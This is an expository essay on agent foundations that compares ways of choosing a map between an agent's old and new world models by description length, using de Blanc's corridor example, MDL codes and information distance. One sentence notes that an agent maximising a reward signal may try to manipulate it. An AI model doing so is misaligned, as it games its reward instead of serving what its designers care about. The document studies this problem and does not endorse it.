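# Choosing maps between world models by description length

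## The problem of the map and how to count its bits

A planning agent, whether a person or a program, uses a world model and a set of goals. The world model, often called an ontology, is the set of states the agent thinks the world can be in, with rules for how those states change and what the agent observes in each. Decision theory usually writes the goals as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state, with higher numbers for better states. U takes the states of one particular model as its input, so if the agent discovers its model was wrong and adopts another, U no longer applies to anything the agent believes in. For example, a programmer who wants diamonds might write a function that counts carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, and the agent might later adopt a physics that has no atoms among its basic objects.

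The agent needs a map between the two models to keep pursuing the old goal. Usually many maps are possible, and they can give opposite values to the same situation. One family of proposals takes the length of the shortest description of each map, adds the bits still missing from a full description of the new model, and chooses the map with the smallest total. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the idea to goals is part of agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents.

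### From new states to old values

The name "ontological crisis" for this predicament comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). Its example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but the quantum model that replaces the classical one may contain no reference to atoms.

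The agent needs a bridge φ from its new model, M1, to its old model, M0. This function assigns to each state of M1 a state of M0, or a probability distribution over states of M0 where no single one fits. If U is the old utility function, the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)), and the combined function U∘φ is called the translated utility function. Where φ(s) is a distribution, the translated utility is the average of U weighted by probability. For example, if φ(s) is 30% "warm" (utility 1) and 70% "cold" (utility 0), the translated utility of s is 0.3.

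The map should go from the new model, M1, to the old model, M0. Planning in M1 produces forecasts about new states, so the agent needs one utility for each new state, and a map from M1 to M0 provides it. A map from old states to new ones could leave some new states without a value, or give a new state two values by sending old states of different utility to it. A map from new to old gives every new state a single value, even if it merges many new states into one old state.

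An agent's designers can avoid this problem by defining utility on sequences of its raw inputs, which keep their format when its model changes. Marcus Hutter did this for AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the signal on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Anyone who shares his objection has to explain how to obtain the map φ.

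For each new state s, what M0 predicts from φ(s) should match, after translation, what M1 predicts from s. In small models, this requirement often isn't enough to determine φ. Suppose a sealed box has a button. In M0, the mechanism inside is either on or off, a press switches its state, and the agent hears the same click each time. U(on) is 1 and U(off) is 0. In M1, the box holds a different mechanism with states p and q, a press switches between them, and the agent hears that same click. One map sends p to on and q to off, and another sends p to off and q to on. Both get every prediction right, but they give the agent opposite goals. A third map sends both p and q to a fifty-fifty mixture of on and off. It also gets every prediction right, but it leaves the agent indifferent.

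De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, and to be an isomorphism (a one-to-one match that preserves all the rules) whenever the models have the same structure. No rule can meet both conditions for the button box. Only labels distinguish the two one-to-one maps, so a rule that ignores labels cannot choose between them, and the fifty-fifty map, which ignores labels, is not an isomorphism.

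A third state can break the tie. Suppose that in M0 the mechanism occasionally jams, but only from the on state, and that a jammed mechanism gives no click. If M1 also has a silent state r that can be reached only from q, then q must map to on, because the map that sends q to off makes false predictions. If the mechanism instead jams equally often from either state in both models, the tie returns. Predictions can distinguish between maps only as far as the models are asymmetric. We need another criterion to choose among the maps that remain, and among maps that all predict imperfectly, as is usual when M0 was wrong.

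### Codes, bits and shortest programs

Measuring the length of a bridge requires a code, a rule that turns objects into strings of 0s and 1s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a code for four letters: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. A receiver who gets 0111010110 can decode it only as ADABC, and can do so while reading, because no codeword is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. They matter here because when a message states a bridge and then something else, the receiver has to know where the bridge ends.

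A prefix code can have only a few short codewords. Kraft's inequality states that if the codewords have lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, the sum of the terms 2^(−l) is at most 1. The four lengths above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the code has no room for a fifth letter. For the same reason, at most 2^k objects can have a description of k bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) builds its account of learning on this fact. The inequality also makes codes and probabilities interchangeable. Yang, Shi and colleagues explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) that any probability distribution Q yields a code that uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for an outcome x, which is optimal to within one bit. An outcome of probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an outcome of probability 1/64 takes six.

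The most general code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string that repeats 01 a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input. If y is x with every 0 and 1 exchanged, K(y|x) is tiny, even if x records a million coin tosses and K(y) is close to a million. By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language (the reference machine) changes K by at most a constant. That constant may still exceed the difference between two bridges.

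No program computes K for every string. Bédard proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that no phrase of twenty syllables describes. If some program did compute K, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and output the first whose complexity exceeds a bound B. This second program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions plus about 2 log₂ B bits to state B, which is less than B bits in total when B is large. It would therefore describe in fewer than B bits a string that has no description that short, which is a contradiction. Scoring actual bridges therefore requires a specific, computable code. From here on, L(x) means the length of x in such a code.

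In a two-part code, a sender transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D encoded with the help of H, using L(H) + L(D|H) bits in total. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the code with a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. The sender states the coefficients of a quadratic law, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times from the law.

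The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the hypothesis is a set of possibilities and the rest of the message gives the data's position in a list of that set. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* analyses this form. Suppose a string of 10,000 bits contains 2,000 ones. Stating the hypothesis "exactly 2,000 ones" takes about 14 bits, and giving the string's position among all strings with that many ones takes about 7,200. Writing the string out directly takes 10,000.

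### The score for a bridge

Now put the bridge in the place of the hypothesis and the new model in the place of the data. Sender and receiver both hold M0, and the sender wants the receiver to end up with M1. The criterion is to choose the φ that minimises

L(φ) + L(M1 | φ, M0).

The second term is the residual: the bits still needed to write down M1 once the receiver has M0 and φ.

Suppose a circular building has 100 rooms, each with walls in one of 16 colours. Every colour occurs, and the colours follow no pattern, so they take 4 bits per room, or 400 bits in all. The agent walks from room to room and sees the colour of the room it is in. M0 is its old plan, and U gives 1 to room 17 and 0 to every other room. M1 is a new survey that starts its numbering at a door 30 rooms further on and corrects the colours of five rooms. We assume that the constant map below takes 10 bits to state and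 the shift takes 20, and we count only the colours in the residual.

| Bridge | L(φ) | Residual | Total | New rooms with utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant map: every new room goes to old room 1 | 10 | 400 | 410 | none |
| Shift: new room n goes to old room n + 30, counting round the circle | 20 | 60 | 80 | room 87 |
| Lookup table: each new room goes to some old room of the same colour | 664 | 0 | 664 | whichever rooms the table happens to send to 17 |

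With the shift, the receiver looks up the colour of old room n + 30 and needs only the repairs. Stating how many there are takes about 7 bits, and each of the five takes about 6.6 bits for the room and 4 for its colour. The table has 100 entries, and each takes 6.64 bits because it names one of 100 rooms.

Without the term L(φ), the lookup table would come out best, because its residual is zero. It would also come out best for a survey of an entirely different building, since every colour in the new building has an old room to match. The table has moved the information about M1 into the bridge. A shorter table, which points each new room to the lowest-numbered old room of the right colour, still takes 4 bits per entry, or 400 in all, which is exactly what it saves. A bridge in the form of a program could even carry a complete copy of M1 in a comment, and L(φ) would count the bits of that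 copy. Murena (2022), in *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, makes the same observation about word forms such as "play" and "played". A model that lists every valid pair in the language is perfectly accurate but extremely long.

Without the residual, the constant map would score best, because few descriptions are shorter than "always room 1". But it translates U into a function that is 0 everywhere, so the agent would have no preference about where it goes. With both terms, the shift has the smallest total, and it moves the utility of old room 17 to new room 87, which is the same physical room.

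The criterion can rule out the constant map only if the code for M1 uses M0 through φ and in no other way. The example met this condition, because the receiver could consult the old plan only by looking up φ(n), one room at a time. Suppose instead that the rest of the message may be any program with free access to M0, so that the residual is K(M1|φ, M0). For every φ, a description of φ followed by that program is itself a program that turns M0 into M1, so the total cannot be more than a constant number of bits below K(M1|M0). The constant map always comes within a constant number of bits of this bound, whatever the two models are, because it takes only a few bits to describe and the program can ignore it and turn M0 into M1 by the shortest route. A natural rule that meets the condition computes what M0 predicts at φ(s) for each new state s and counts −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability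 that this prediction gave to what M1 actually contains.

Even with that restriction, a bridge can save at most the number of bits needed to write M1 from scratch, which is small if M1 consists of a few short laws. A bridge that finds temperature, as a classical physicist understood it, in a quantum state could easily be longer than those laws. The constant map would then give the shortest description, even though the agent has a perfectly good goal to translate. The criterion works best when the new model is long and much of it repeats the old one.

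### Coding the model and coding the observations

This score treats the rules and tables of M1 as the data. MDL is more commonly applied to observations, and the agent may well have used it that way when it adopted M1, by finding the model that minimises L(M1) + L(observations | M1). No bridge appears in that sum. In the button box, replacing a bridge with its reverse changes neither term, so the evidence that led the agent to adopt M1 does not help it choose φ.

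One could include the bridge by coding the observations with M0's predictions at φ(s). The score would then weight each part of M1 by how often the agent has been there. If the agent has walked through ten rooms of the building, the five corrected colours would add no bits unless they were in those ten. Coding the model counts all hundred rooms equally, visited or not. I see no reason in the goal itself to prefer either weighting, since the room that matters may be one the agent has seen every day or one it knows only from the plan.

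Murena's score is K(M|M^S) + K(data|M), the length of a model M for a new domain given a model M^S from an old one, plus the length of the new data given M. He calls the old model reusable when access to it shortens the total. The link between the two models is contained in the shortest program that produces M from M^S, which is enough to measure whether an analogy will work. But an agent that has to translate a goal needs the link as a separate object, because it has to compute U∘φ.

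### A method made for data

In 1964, as part of a theory of inductive inference, Ray Solomonoff proposed that the ultimate model of a data sequence is the shortest program that prints it. Andrey Kolmogorov, who was concerned with the information in individual objects, independently arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1965. Inspired by Kolmogorov's paper, Jorma Rissanen developed MDL as a practical statistical method in a series of papers from 1978 on.

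Rissanen's method chooses hypotheses about data, and the arguments for it also concern data. Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a strategy for small samples, and rejects the interpretation that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. For example, a polynomial of high enough degree fits every point in a small sample but predicts new points badly. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a related bound. If the true rule has a k-bit description, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples needs on the order of k/ε examples to reduce its error on new examples from the same source to ε.

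In both arguments, new data can expose a bad hypothesis. A bridge can't be tested this way, because M1 makes all the agent's predictions with or without φ. For example, no later click from the button box will reveal that p was "off" all along. Applying MDL to bridges therefore extends the method and needs a separate defence.

Choosing a bridge with a two-part code also has a weakness that statisticians have largely removed from their own methods. A hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so Grünwald warns that the two-part method is "in danger of becoming arbitrary." *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise stresses how much freedom there is in specifying a two-part code. Refined MDL, the modern version, avoids this problem for many statistical families by coding the data with the whole family of hypotheses at once, without picking one. Yang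 and colleagues also point out that two-part codes are generally suboptimal among universal codes of this kind. But an agent that has to act on U∘φ needs a particular bridge, or an explicit weighting of several, so the calculation must still include the code for bridges and any arbitrariness in it.

One argument for short totals does carry over, because it depends only on short codewords being scarce. At most 2^80 of the 2^400 possible colourings of the building can have a description of 80 bits or fewer. If the survey had nothing to do with the old plan, the chance that any bridge would bring the total down to 80 bits would be at most 2^−320. The shift is therefore no coincidence, and the two models almost certainly describe the same building. This is much weaker evidence about what U was for, and it hardly separates two bridges with totals of 80 and 83 bits. If the programmer cared about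 the number on the door, and the surveyors have since put up their new numbers, the agent should go to new room 17, although the shift sends that room to old room 47.

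## A corridor that turns out longer: maps scored by prediction error and by bits

De Blanc's paper also gives a method for finding a bridge, which he tried on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four rooms and then learns that the corridor has five. The method measures how badly each model predicts the other when maps translate between them, and it doesn't count the length of the maps. The example is small enough that we can also calculate the two-part score of every map that sends each new room to a single old room. Some maps are good by one criterion but not by the other.

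### Two corridors written as tables

De Blanc works with finite state models, whose states the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model with n hidden states has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, and each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one previous state. It also has an output matrix A, and each column gives the probabilities of the readings in one state. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same actions and readings, because these belong to the agent's body.

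In M0, four rooms stand in a row. The agent can move left or right, and if it pushes against the end of the corridor it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for old room 4 and 0 for the others. M1 has one more room in the middle:

| New room | After "left" | After "right" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
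| 1 | 1 | 2 | left end |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | neither |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | neither |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | neither |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | right end |

De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. "Stretching plausibility a bit", he also accepts the room one step before the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

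### How de Blanc scores a map

De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so here it is a matrix with five columns (one per new room) and four rows (one per old room). Besides the two conditions described earlier, he asks that φ be nearly an isomorphism when the models are nearly isomorphic. An isomorphism has an inverse, so he also looks for a second stochastic map, from old rooms to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not undo φ exactly.

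With both maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict with M0 what "left" does in new room 5, we translate room 5 into old rooms with φ, apply "left" in M0, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T0ˣφ, which should be close to T1ˣ. Similarly, φT1ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T0ˣ. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if they can simulate each other's steps in this way.

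De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *A Note on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (Osaki, 2026) defines D(p‖q) as the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p using the code that is best for q. Suppose p gives probability 1 to "left end" and q gives "left end" and "neither" one half each. Then D(p‖q) is 1 bit, but D(q‖p) is infinite because p gives probability zero to "neither", which sometimes occurs under q.

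For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of corresponding columns. He then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T1ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T0ˣφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σₓ D(T0ˣ ‖ φT1ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹).

The second and fourth terms follow his prose, where he says A0∘φ should be close to A1 and A1∘φ⁻¹ close to A0. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A0φ and φA1φ⁻¹ instead, but these products are undefined. For example, A0φ has three rows, one for each reading, while φ⁻¹ can only multiply a matrix with four rows, one for each old room. Both models use the same readings, so the readings don't need to be translated back.

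In every column of these two corridors, one outcome has probability 1. The divergence of a column is therefore −log₂ of the probability that the simulation gave to that outcome. This divergence is the natural residual from the previous section.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why de Blanc chose this asymmetric divergence and whether it might make an agent behave erratically as it changes models. The asymmetry does limited harm, because exchanging the two models and exchanging φ with φ⁻¹ reorders the four parts of the sum without changing the total. The order inside each divergence does matter. "Left" leads to four different rooms in M1 but only three in M0, so no pair of maps can reproduce T1 exactly. If the simulation came first in each divergence, any probability it put on a wrong room would make the sum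 infinite, so every pair of maps would get the same infinite score.

Another commenter in the same discussion thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models.

### What the search found

De Blanc minimised the sum by hill climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that lower the score. Different starts led to several local optima. The best of 10 runs gave this φ:

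| New room | Old room, with probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The φ⁻¹ from the same run sends old rooms 1 and 4 to the two ends of the new corridor. It sends old room 2 to new room 2 with probability 0.715 and to new room 3 with probability 0.270, and it treats old room 3 in nearly the mirror-image way. The translated utility is 1 for new room 5 and 0 for the rest, which agrees with de Blanc's first intuition. (Whether U∘φ is the right way to carry a goal across, even with a good φ, is a separate question.)

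De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to identity matrices, so mapping a room to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This works well for the ends of the corridor, and old rooms 2 and 3 return to themselves about 85% of the time. But new room 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time and otherwise becomes room 2 or room 4. The old model has only four rooms, so φ blurs the middle of the corridor, where U is 0 anyway.

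We can check the score by hand. For maps of this shape, the sum is smallest when φ splits room 3 evenly and φ⁻¹ uses weights of 0.71 and 0.29, close to what de Blanc's program found. The minimum is 9.80 bits, of which 7.55 come from the terms that compare M1 with its simulation.

### A map that costs nothing

Writing out the tables of M1 from scratch takes 31.14 bits. Each of the ten destinations is one of five rooms (log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits), and each of the five readings is one of three (log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits). Given de Blanc's maps, the tables take only 7.55 bits, but the receiver would also need the maps themselves, φ and φ⁻¹, which have forty entries between them that the objective doesn't count.

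*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) proposes an earlier criterion that also leaves out the bits needed to describe the map. It looks for a function Φ that summarises an agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards as a state. It scores Φ by the bits needed to write down the resulting sequence of states, given the actions, plus the bits needed for the rewards, given the states. In a small example, the observations are coin flips and the reward depends on the last two. By Hutter's formulas, after 1,000 steps a Φ that remembers nothing needs about 2,015 bits, one that remembers the last flip needs about 2,036, and one that remembers the last two needs about 1,096, so the criterion picks the right summary.

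Hutter's formula picks the coarser summary because a finer one normally has more states, and their sequence takes more bits. This preference for coarser summaries can fail. If Φ returns the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so each state has only one successor and one reward on record. The formula gives zero bits to a choice with one recorded option, so this useless summary gets a total of zero bits. Hutter says that the coding breaks down in this case, and that his formula does not give a usual code length for a model plus its data. Counting the bits needed to describe Φ would not by itself rule this summary out, because "return the whole history" is a short program.

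### A two-part score for the corridor

The calculation below uses a two-part code, which de Blanc did not use, to score maps for his corridor that send each new room to exactly one old room. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 of these maps, and we can write each as a list. For example, (1,2,2,3,4) sends new rooms 2 and 3 to old room 2. Each list takes 5·log₂ 4 = 10 bits. If we also allowed an even split between two old rooms, each new room would have ten options and the list would take 16.6 bits.

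The residual consists of corrections, which Quinlan and Rivest (1989) show how to code in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. To transmit the classes of a set of objects, their sender transmits a decision tree, which classifies the objects by a series of questions, followed by a list of the objects it misclassifies. The sender first states how many exceptions there are, then which ones. If there are k exceptions among n objects, and k can be anything from 0 to n, this takes log₂(n+1) + log₂ C(n,k) bits, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from n. They allow fractions of a bit because a code for many messages at once can come as close to the fractional total as we like.

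For the corridor, the receiver has M0 and φ and predicts each of the ten moves in M1. From new room s, the receiver looks up old room φ(s) and applies the move in M0. The prediction is right if the true destination maps to the old room that results. The sender then adds:

- the number of wrong predictions, from 0 to 10 (log₂ 11 bits), and which ones they are;
- the right old room for each wrong prediction, out of the three others (log₂ 3 bits each);
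- for each destination whose old room stands for several new rooms, which of these it is (1 bit if there are two);
- the number of wrong sensor readings, from 0 to 5 (log₂ 6 bits), which ones they are, and the right reading for each (1 bit, since two others remain).

The map (1,2,2,3,4) gets all five readings right but two moves wrong. In new room 2, M0 predicts that "right" leads to old room 3, but the agent arrives in new room 3, which the map assigns to old room 2. In new room 3, M0 predicts that "left" leads to the left end of the corridor, but the agent arrives one room short of it. The map (1,2,3,4,4) gets one move wrong, "left" from new room 5, and one reading wrong. It assigns new room 4 to the right end of the old corridor, so M0 predicts the reading "right end" there, but the agent sees neither end.

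| Part of the message | (1,2,2,3,4) | (1,2,3,4,4) |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 10 | 10 |
| How many moves are wrong | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Which moves | 5.49 | 3.32 |
| The right old rooms | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Choice between merged rooms | 4 | 4 |
| How many readings are wrong | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Which readings | 0 | 2.32 |
| The right readings | 0 | 1 |
| Total, rounded after adding | 28.71 | 28.27 |

The mirror images of these maps, (1,2,3,3,4) and (1,1,2,3,4), have the same totals. Together, the four maps are all the ways to double one old room and keep the rest in order.

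None of the 1,024 maps scores below 28.27 bits. If a map gets at most one move wrong, then either all five "right" moves or all five "left" moves must be correct. All the "right" moves are correct only if the list rises one room at a time until it reaches old room 4 and stays there, as in (1,2,3,4,4) and (2,3,4,4,4). Of those lists, only (1,2,3,4,4) also gets four "left" moves correct. By the same argument for "left" moves, only (1,1,2,3,4) gets all of them and four "right" moves correct. Every other map gets at least two moves wrong. Each new room is the destination of exactly two moves, so merging two rooms always adds 4 bits, and merging more adds more. The total for a map with two or more wrong moves is therefore at least 28.71 bits. By a similar count, only the four in-order maps take fewer than the 31.14 bits needed to send M1 with no map.

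The best map therefore saves only 2.87 bits. By the counting argument of the previous section, about one in seven sets of tables with no connection to M0 could do as well under this code. Quinlan and Rivest found the same problem with small data. For a table of 14 Saturday mornings, a tree that classified every morning correctly took 23.75 bits to send, while sending the classes directly took 14, so their criterion rejected the tree. The corridor would look less like a coincidence under a code that used 1 bit to say that one old room is doubled and 2 more to name the room. All four maps would then take 7 fewer bits, but their order would stay the same.

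### Which room is the goal?

The two maps that take the fewest bits assign the goal's utility of 1 to different rooms. The map (1,1,2,3,4) gives it only to new room 5, while (1,2,3,4,4) gives it to both new rooms 4 and 5. No map that gives utility 1 to room 4 alone takes fewer bits than sending no map, so the criterion rules out de Blanc's "one step away" reading, but it doesn't settle whether room 4 is as good as room 5.

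The choice of map would hardly affect an agent that could only walk, because always moving right is an optimal plan under all four maps. It would matter if the agent had to take a loss to make the last step. With (1,2,3,4,4) the agent would accept no loss to go from room 4 to room 5, and with the other three maps it would accept a loss of up to the full value of its goal.

The two maps with the shortest descriptions tie exactly because of a symmetry, as the two one-to-one maps of the button box did. Swapping "left" and "right" and reversing both corridors turns each map into the other, so any code that treats left and right alike must give them the same length. The utility function distinguishes left from right, but it isn't part of the score. Averaging over the four maps would avoid the choice, but it would give room 4 a value somewhere between 0 and 1.

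The maps that merge at an end beat the maps that merge in the middle by 0.43 bits, and this is a near-tie: a harmless change of code can reverse it. Suppose the sender writes every correction in a plain two-bit field, as a programmer might, and spends no effort on fractions of a bit. A corrected room then costs 2 bits where it used to cost 1.58, and a corrected reading costs 2 where it used to cost 1. The ranking reverses:

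| Map | Total, efficient corrections | Total, two-bit corrections | New rooms with utility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,3,4) | 28.27 | 29.69 | 5 |
| (1,2,2,3,4) | 28.71 | 29.54 | 5 |
| (1,2,3,3,4) | 28.71 | 29.54 | 5 |
| (1,2,3,4,4) | 28.27 | 29.69 | 4 and 5 |

With two-bit fields, both winning maps make room 5 the only goal. So whether the agent judges room 4 good enough can depend on how the sender formats corrections.

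Quinlan and Rivest warn that such details matter, because an inefficient code for trees produces trees that are too small, and an inefficient code for exceptions produces trees that are too large. They could test their codes on the third of each data set that they had held back. On two of their six data sets, the criterion produced much worse trees than a rival method, and they suspected their codes were the cause. When they counted the bits for exceptions twice, the error rate on one of these fell from 17.9% to 11.5%. Nobody can tune a code for bridges in this way, because new data can't test a bridge.

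The near-tie depends partly on the corridor's length. If an agent believes there are ten rooms and finds eleven, the same code takes 60.74 bits with the maps that merge rooms at an end, 62.84 with those that merge rooms in the middle, and 93.54 with no map. The end maps still give the shorter total when each room is written in a plain four-bit field and each reading in a two-bit field. Correcting a move means naming one of many rooms, which takes more bits as the corridor gets longer, while the right reading is always one of two. A longer corridor therefore makes the code favor maps with one fewer false move, even if they have an extra false reading. The left-end and right-end maps still tie exactly.

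### Why the two criteria disagree

De Blanc's objective is infinite for the two maps that take the fewest bits. In new room 4, the agent sees neither end of the corridor. The map (1,2,3,4,4) sends this room to old room 4, where M0 gives the reading "neither" a probability of zero. The term D(A1 ‖ A0φ) is then infinite whatever φ⁻¹ is, because φ⁻¹ doesn't appear in it. The map (1,1,2,3,4) fails in new room 2 for the same reason.

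A map that gets a move wrong can still have a finite score, because φ⁻¹ can give the true destination a positive probability. Under (1,2,2,3,4), M0 predicts that "left" from new room 3 leads to old room 1, but the agent arrives in new room 2. The score is finite if φ⁻¹ sends old room 1 to new room 2 a quarter of the time. With the best φ⁻¹, this map scores 10.49 bits, only 0.69 more than de Blanc's split of the middle room.

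In the two-part code, a false reading adds a finite number of bits, 3.32 in this corridor, because the message has a place for corrections. One could also make de Blanc's objective finite by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the probabilities, so that nothing has probability zero. Osaki notes that people often do this when they compute divergences from data. If we mix 1% into M0's predictions, a false reading adds 8.2 bits, and if we mix in 0.1%, it adds 11.6. The penalty depends on the percentage we choose, which the two models don't determine.

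I don't think an infinite penalty is obviously wrong here. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and it can see whether it is there. A map that calls room 4 the right end contradicts that reading, while a map that blurs the middle of the corridor only misplaces the agent among rooms it doesn't care about. But de Blanc's objective doesn't take this into account either, and would penalize a false reading just as heavily if the reading had nothing to do with the goal.

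The objective also does not settle the value of room 4. It excludes the map that sends new room 4 to old room 4 with certainty, but not one that does so half the time. Let φ send new rooms 1, 2, 3 and 5 to old rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and split new room 4 evenly between old rooms 3 and 4. Let φ⁻¹ send old room 3 to new rooms 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.71 and 0.29, and old room 4 to new rooms 5 and 4 with the same probabilities. The false reading now adds 1 bit, but reductions elsewhere offset it, so the sum is 9.80 bits, the same as for the map that de Blanc reports.

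If his program used the output terms from his prose, the random starting point would have decided which of the two maps it found. Room 4 is worth 0 under the map he reports and 0.5 under the other. If the agent had to choose between room 4 for certain and a 40% chance of room 5, with a room worth 0 otherwise, it would gamble under the first map and take room 4 under the second.

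## Information distance and normalized compression distance

De Blanc's objective counts errors in both directions, from the new corridor to the old one and back, while the two-part score counts only the bits needed to get from M0 to M1. Algorithmic information theory also has a two-way measure, the information distance, which applies to any two strings, including two world models written out as files. It measures how much information must be added to each file to produce the other. This is close to the problem of choosing a bridge, but not the same.

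### One program for both directions

In *Information Distance*, Bennett, Gács and colleagues (1998) define the distance between strings x and y as the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x and x given y. This program can't be much shorter than K(y|x) or K(x|y), because it does both jobs, and it need not be much longer than their sum, because we could join two separate programs. Bennett and colleagues prove that the information distance equals the larger of the two, max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}, up to a logarithmic term. If the larger complexity is 1,000 bits, the excess is at most some fixed multiple of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.

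In some cases it is easy to see how one program can convert x to y and y to x. The exclusive-or of two bit strings has a 1 wherever they differ. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, their exclusive-or is 1101, and taking the exclusive-or of 1101 with either string gives the other. For two random, unrelated strings of a million bits, K(y|x) and K(x|y) are each about a million, and a program of about a million bits that contains the strings' exclusive-or can convert either string to the other.

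The general proof uses a graph. Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, gives a short version of it for plain complexity, a variant of K in which the machine knows in advance where the program ends:

- Choose a number n and draw a point for every string. Join x and y with a line whenever each has a program of fewer than n bits that produces it from the other. There are fewer than 2ⁿ programs that short, so fewer than 2ⁿ lines meet at any point.
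- A computer can discover these lines one at a time by running all the short programs on all strings in parallel. It gives each new line a colour that no other line at either end has. Fewer than 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ lines compete for colours, so 2ⁿ⁺¹ colours are enough, and n + 1 bits can name any of them.
- The name of the colour works as a program in both directions. Given x and the colour, the machine repeats the discovery process until a line of that colour appears at x, and outputs the string at the other end. If it starts from y, it ends at x.

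This program could take an extremely long time to run. The theorem ignores running time, and Bennett and colleagues point out that if it limited running time, it would conflict with the idea of one-way functions, which are quick to compute and hard to invert. But a planning agent has to evaluate its bridge for every state it considers, so the bridge's running time matters.

The sum K(y|x) + K(x|y) overestimates the bits a converter needs when the same information is useful in both directions, because it counts that information twice. Before this result, it was the natural way to treat the two directions equally. The sum lies between the maximum and twice the maximum. For the two random strings above, the sum is two million bits and the maximum is one million.

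### How exact the equality is

The maps for de Blanc's corridor differed by 0.43 bits, so a logarithmic term could matter. Bennett and colleagues conjectured that the equality does not hold to within a constant. In a 2009 paper on transfer learning, M. M. Hassan Mahmud claimed that it does. Alexander Shen told Bauwens of an error in Mahmud's proof, and Bauwens's *Information Distance Revisited* (2019) shows that the claim is false. His 2020 paper shows that for every n, there are two strings of length n whose information distance exceeds the maximum by at least a constant multiple of log log n.

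Bauwens proves that the equality holds to within a constant if x and y both have length n and the maximum is at least 1.01 log n, which is about 20 bits for strings of a million bits. So the formula becomes more exact as the strings get further apart, which Bauwens calls surprising. With plain complexity, the equality always holds to within a constant, as the colouring argument shows. K uses prefix programs, which must mark where they end, and for very short distances the extra bits this takes can widen the gap.

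Old and new models rarely have equal lengths. For strings of different lengths, Bauwens bounds the gap by a multiple of log log K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. If the pair's complexity is a million bits, log log K(x,y) is about 4. The multiple and the constants in all of these theorems are unknown, so none of the theorems can settle a near-tie of a few bits.

### A coarse old model and a fine new one

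New models are often more detailed than the models they replace. In the earlier example of a building with 100 rooms, colours take 4 bits per room. Suppose the new survey keeps the old numbering and agrees with the old plan on every colour, but also records which of 1,024 furniture arrangements each room has. If the arrangements follow no pattern, they take 10 bits per room, or 1,000 bits in all. We assume that the instruction to delete the furniture column takes 20 bits, and ignore other small overheads.

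| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| K(M0), the old plan alone | 400 |
| K(M1), the new survey alone | 1,400 |
| K(M0\|M1), from new to old | 20 |
| K(M1\|M0), from old to new | 1,000 |
| Maximum of the two directions | 1,000 |
| Sum of the two directions | 1,020 |

To translate a utility function, the agent has to map the new model to the old one, which takes 20 bits. The information distance is 1,000 bits, the length of the furniture list, but the agent doesn't need that list to know what its old goal means in the new model.

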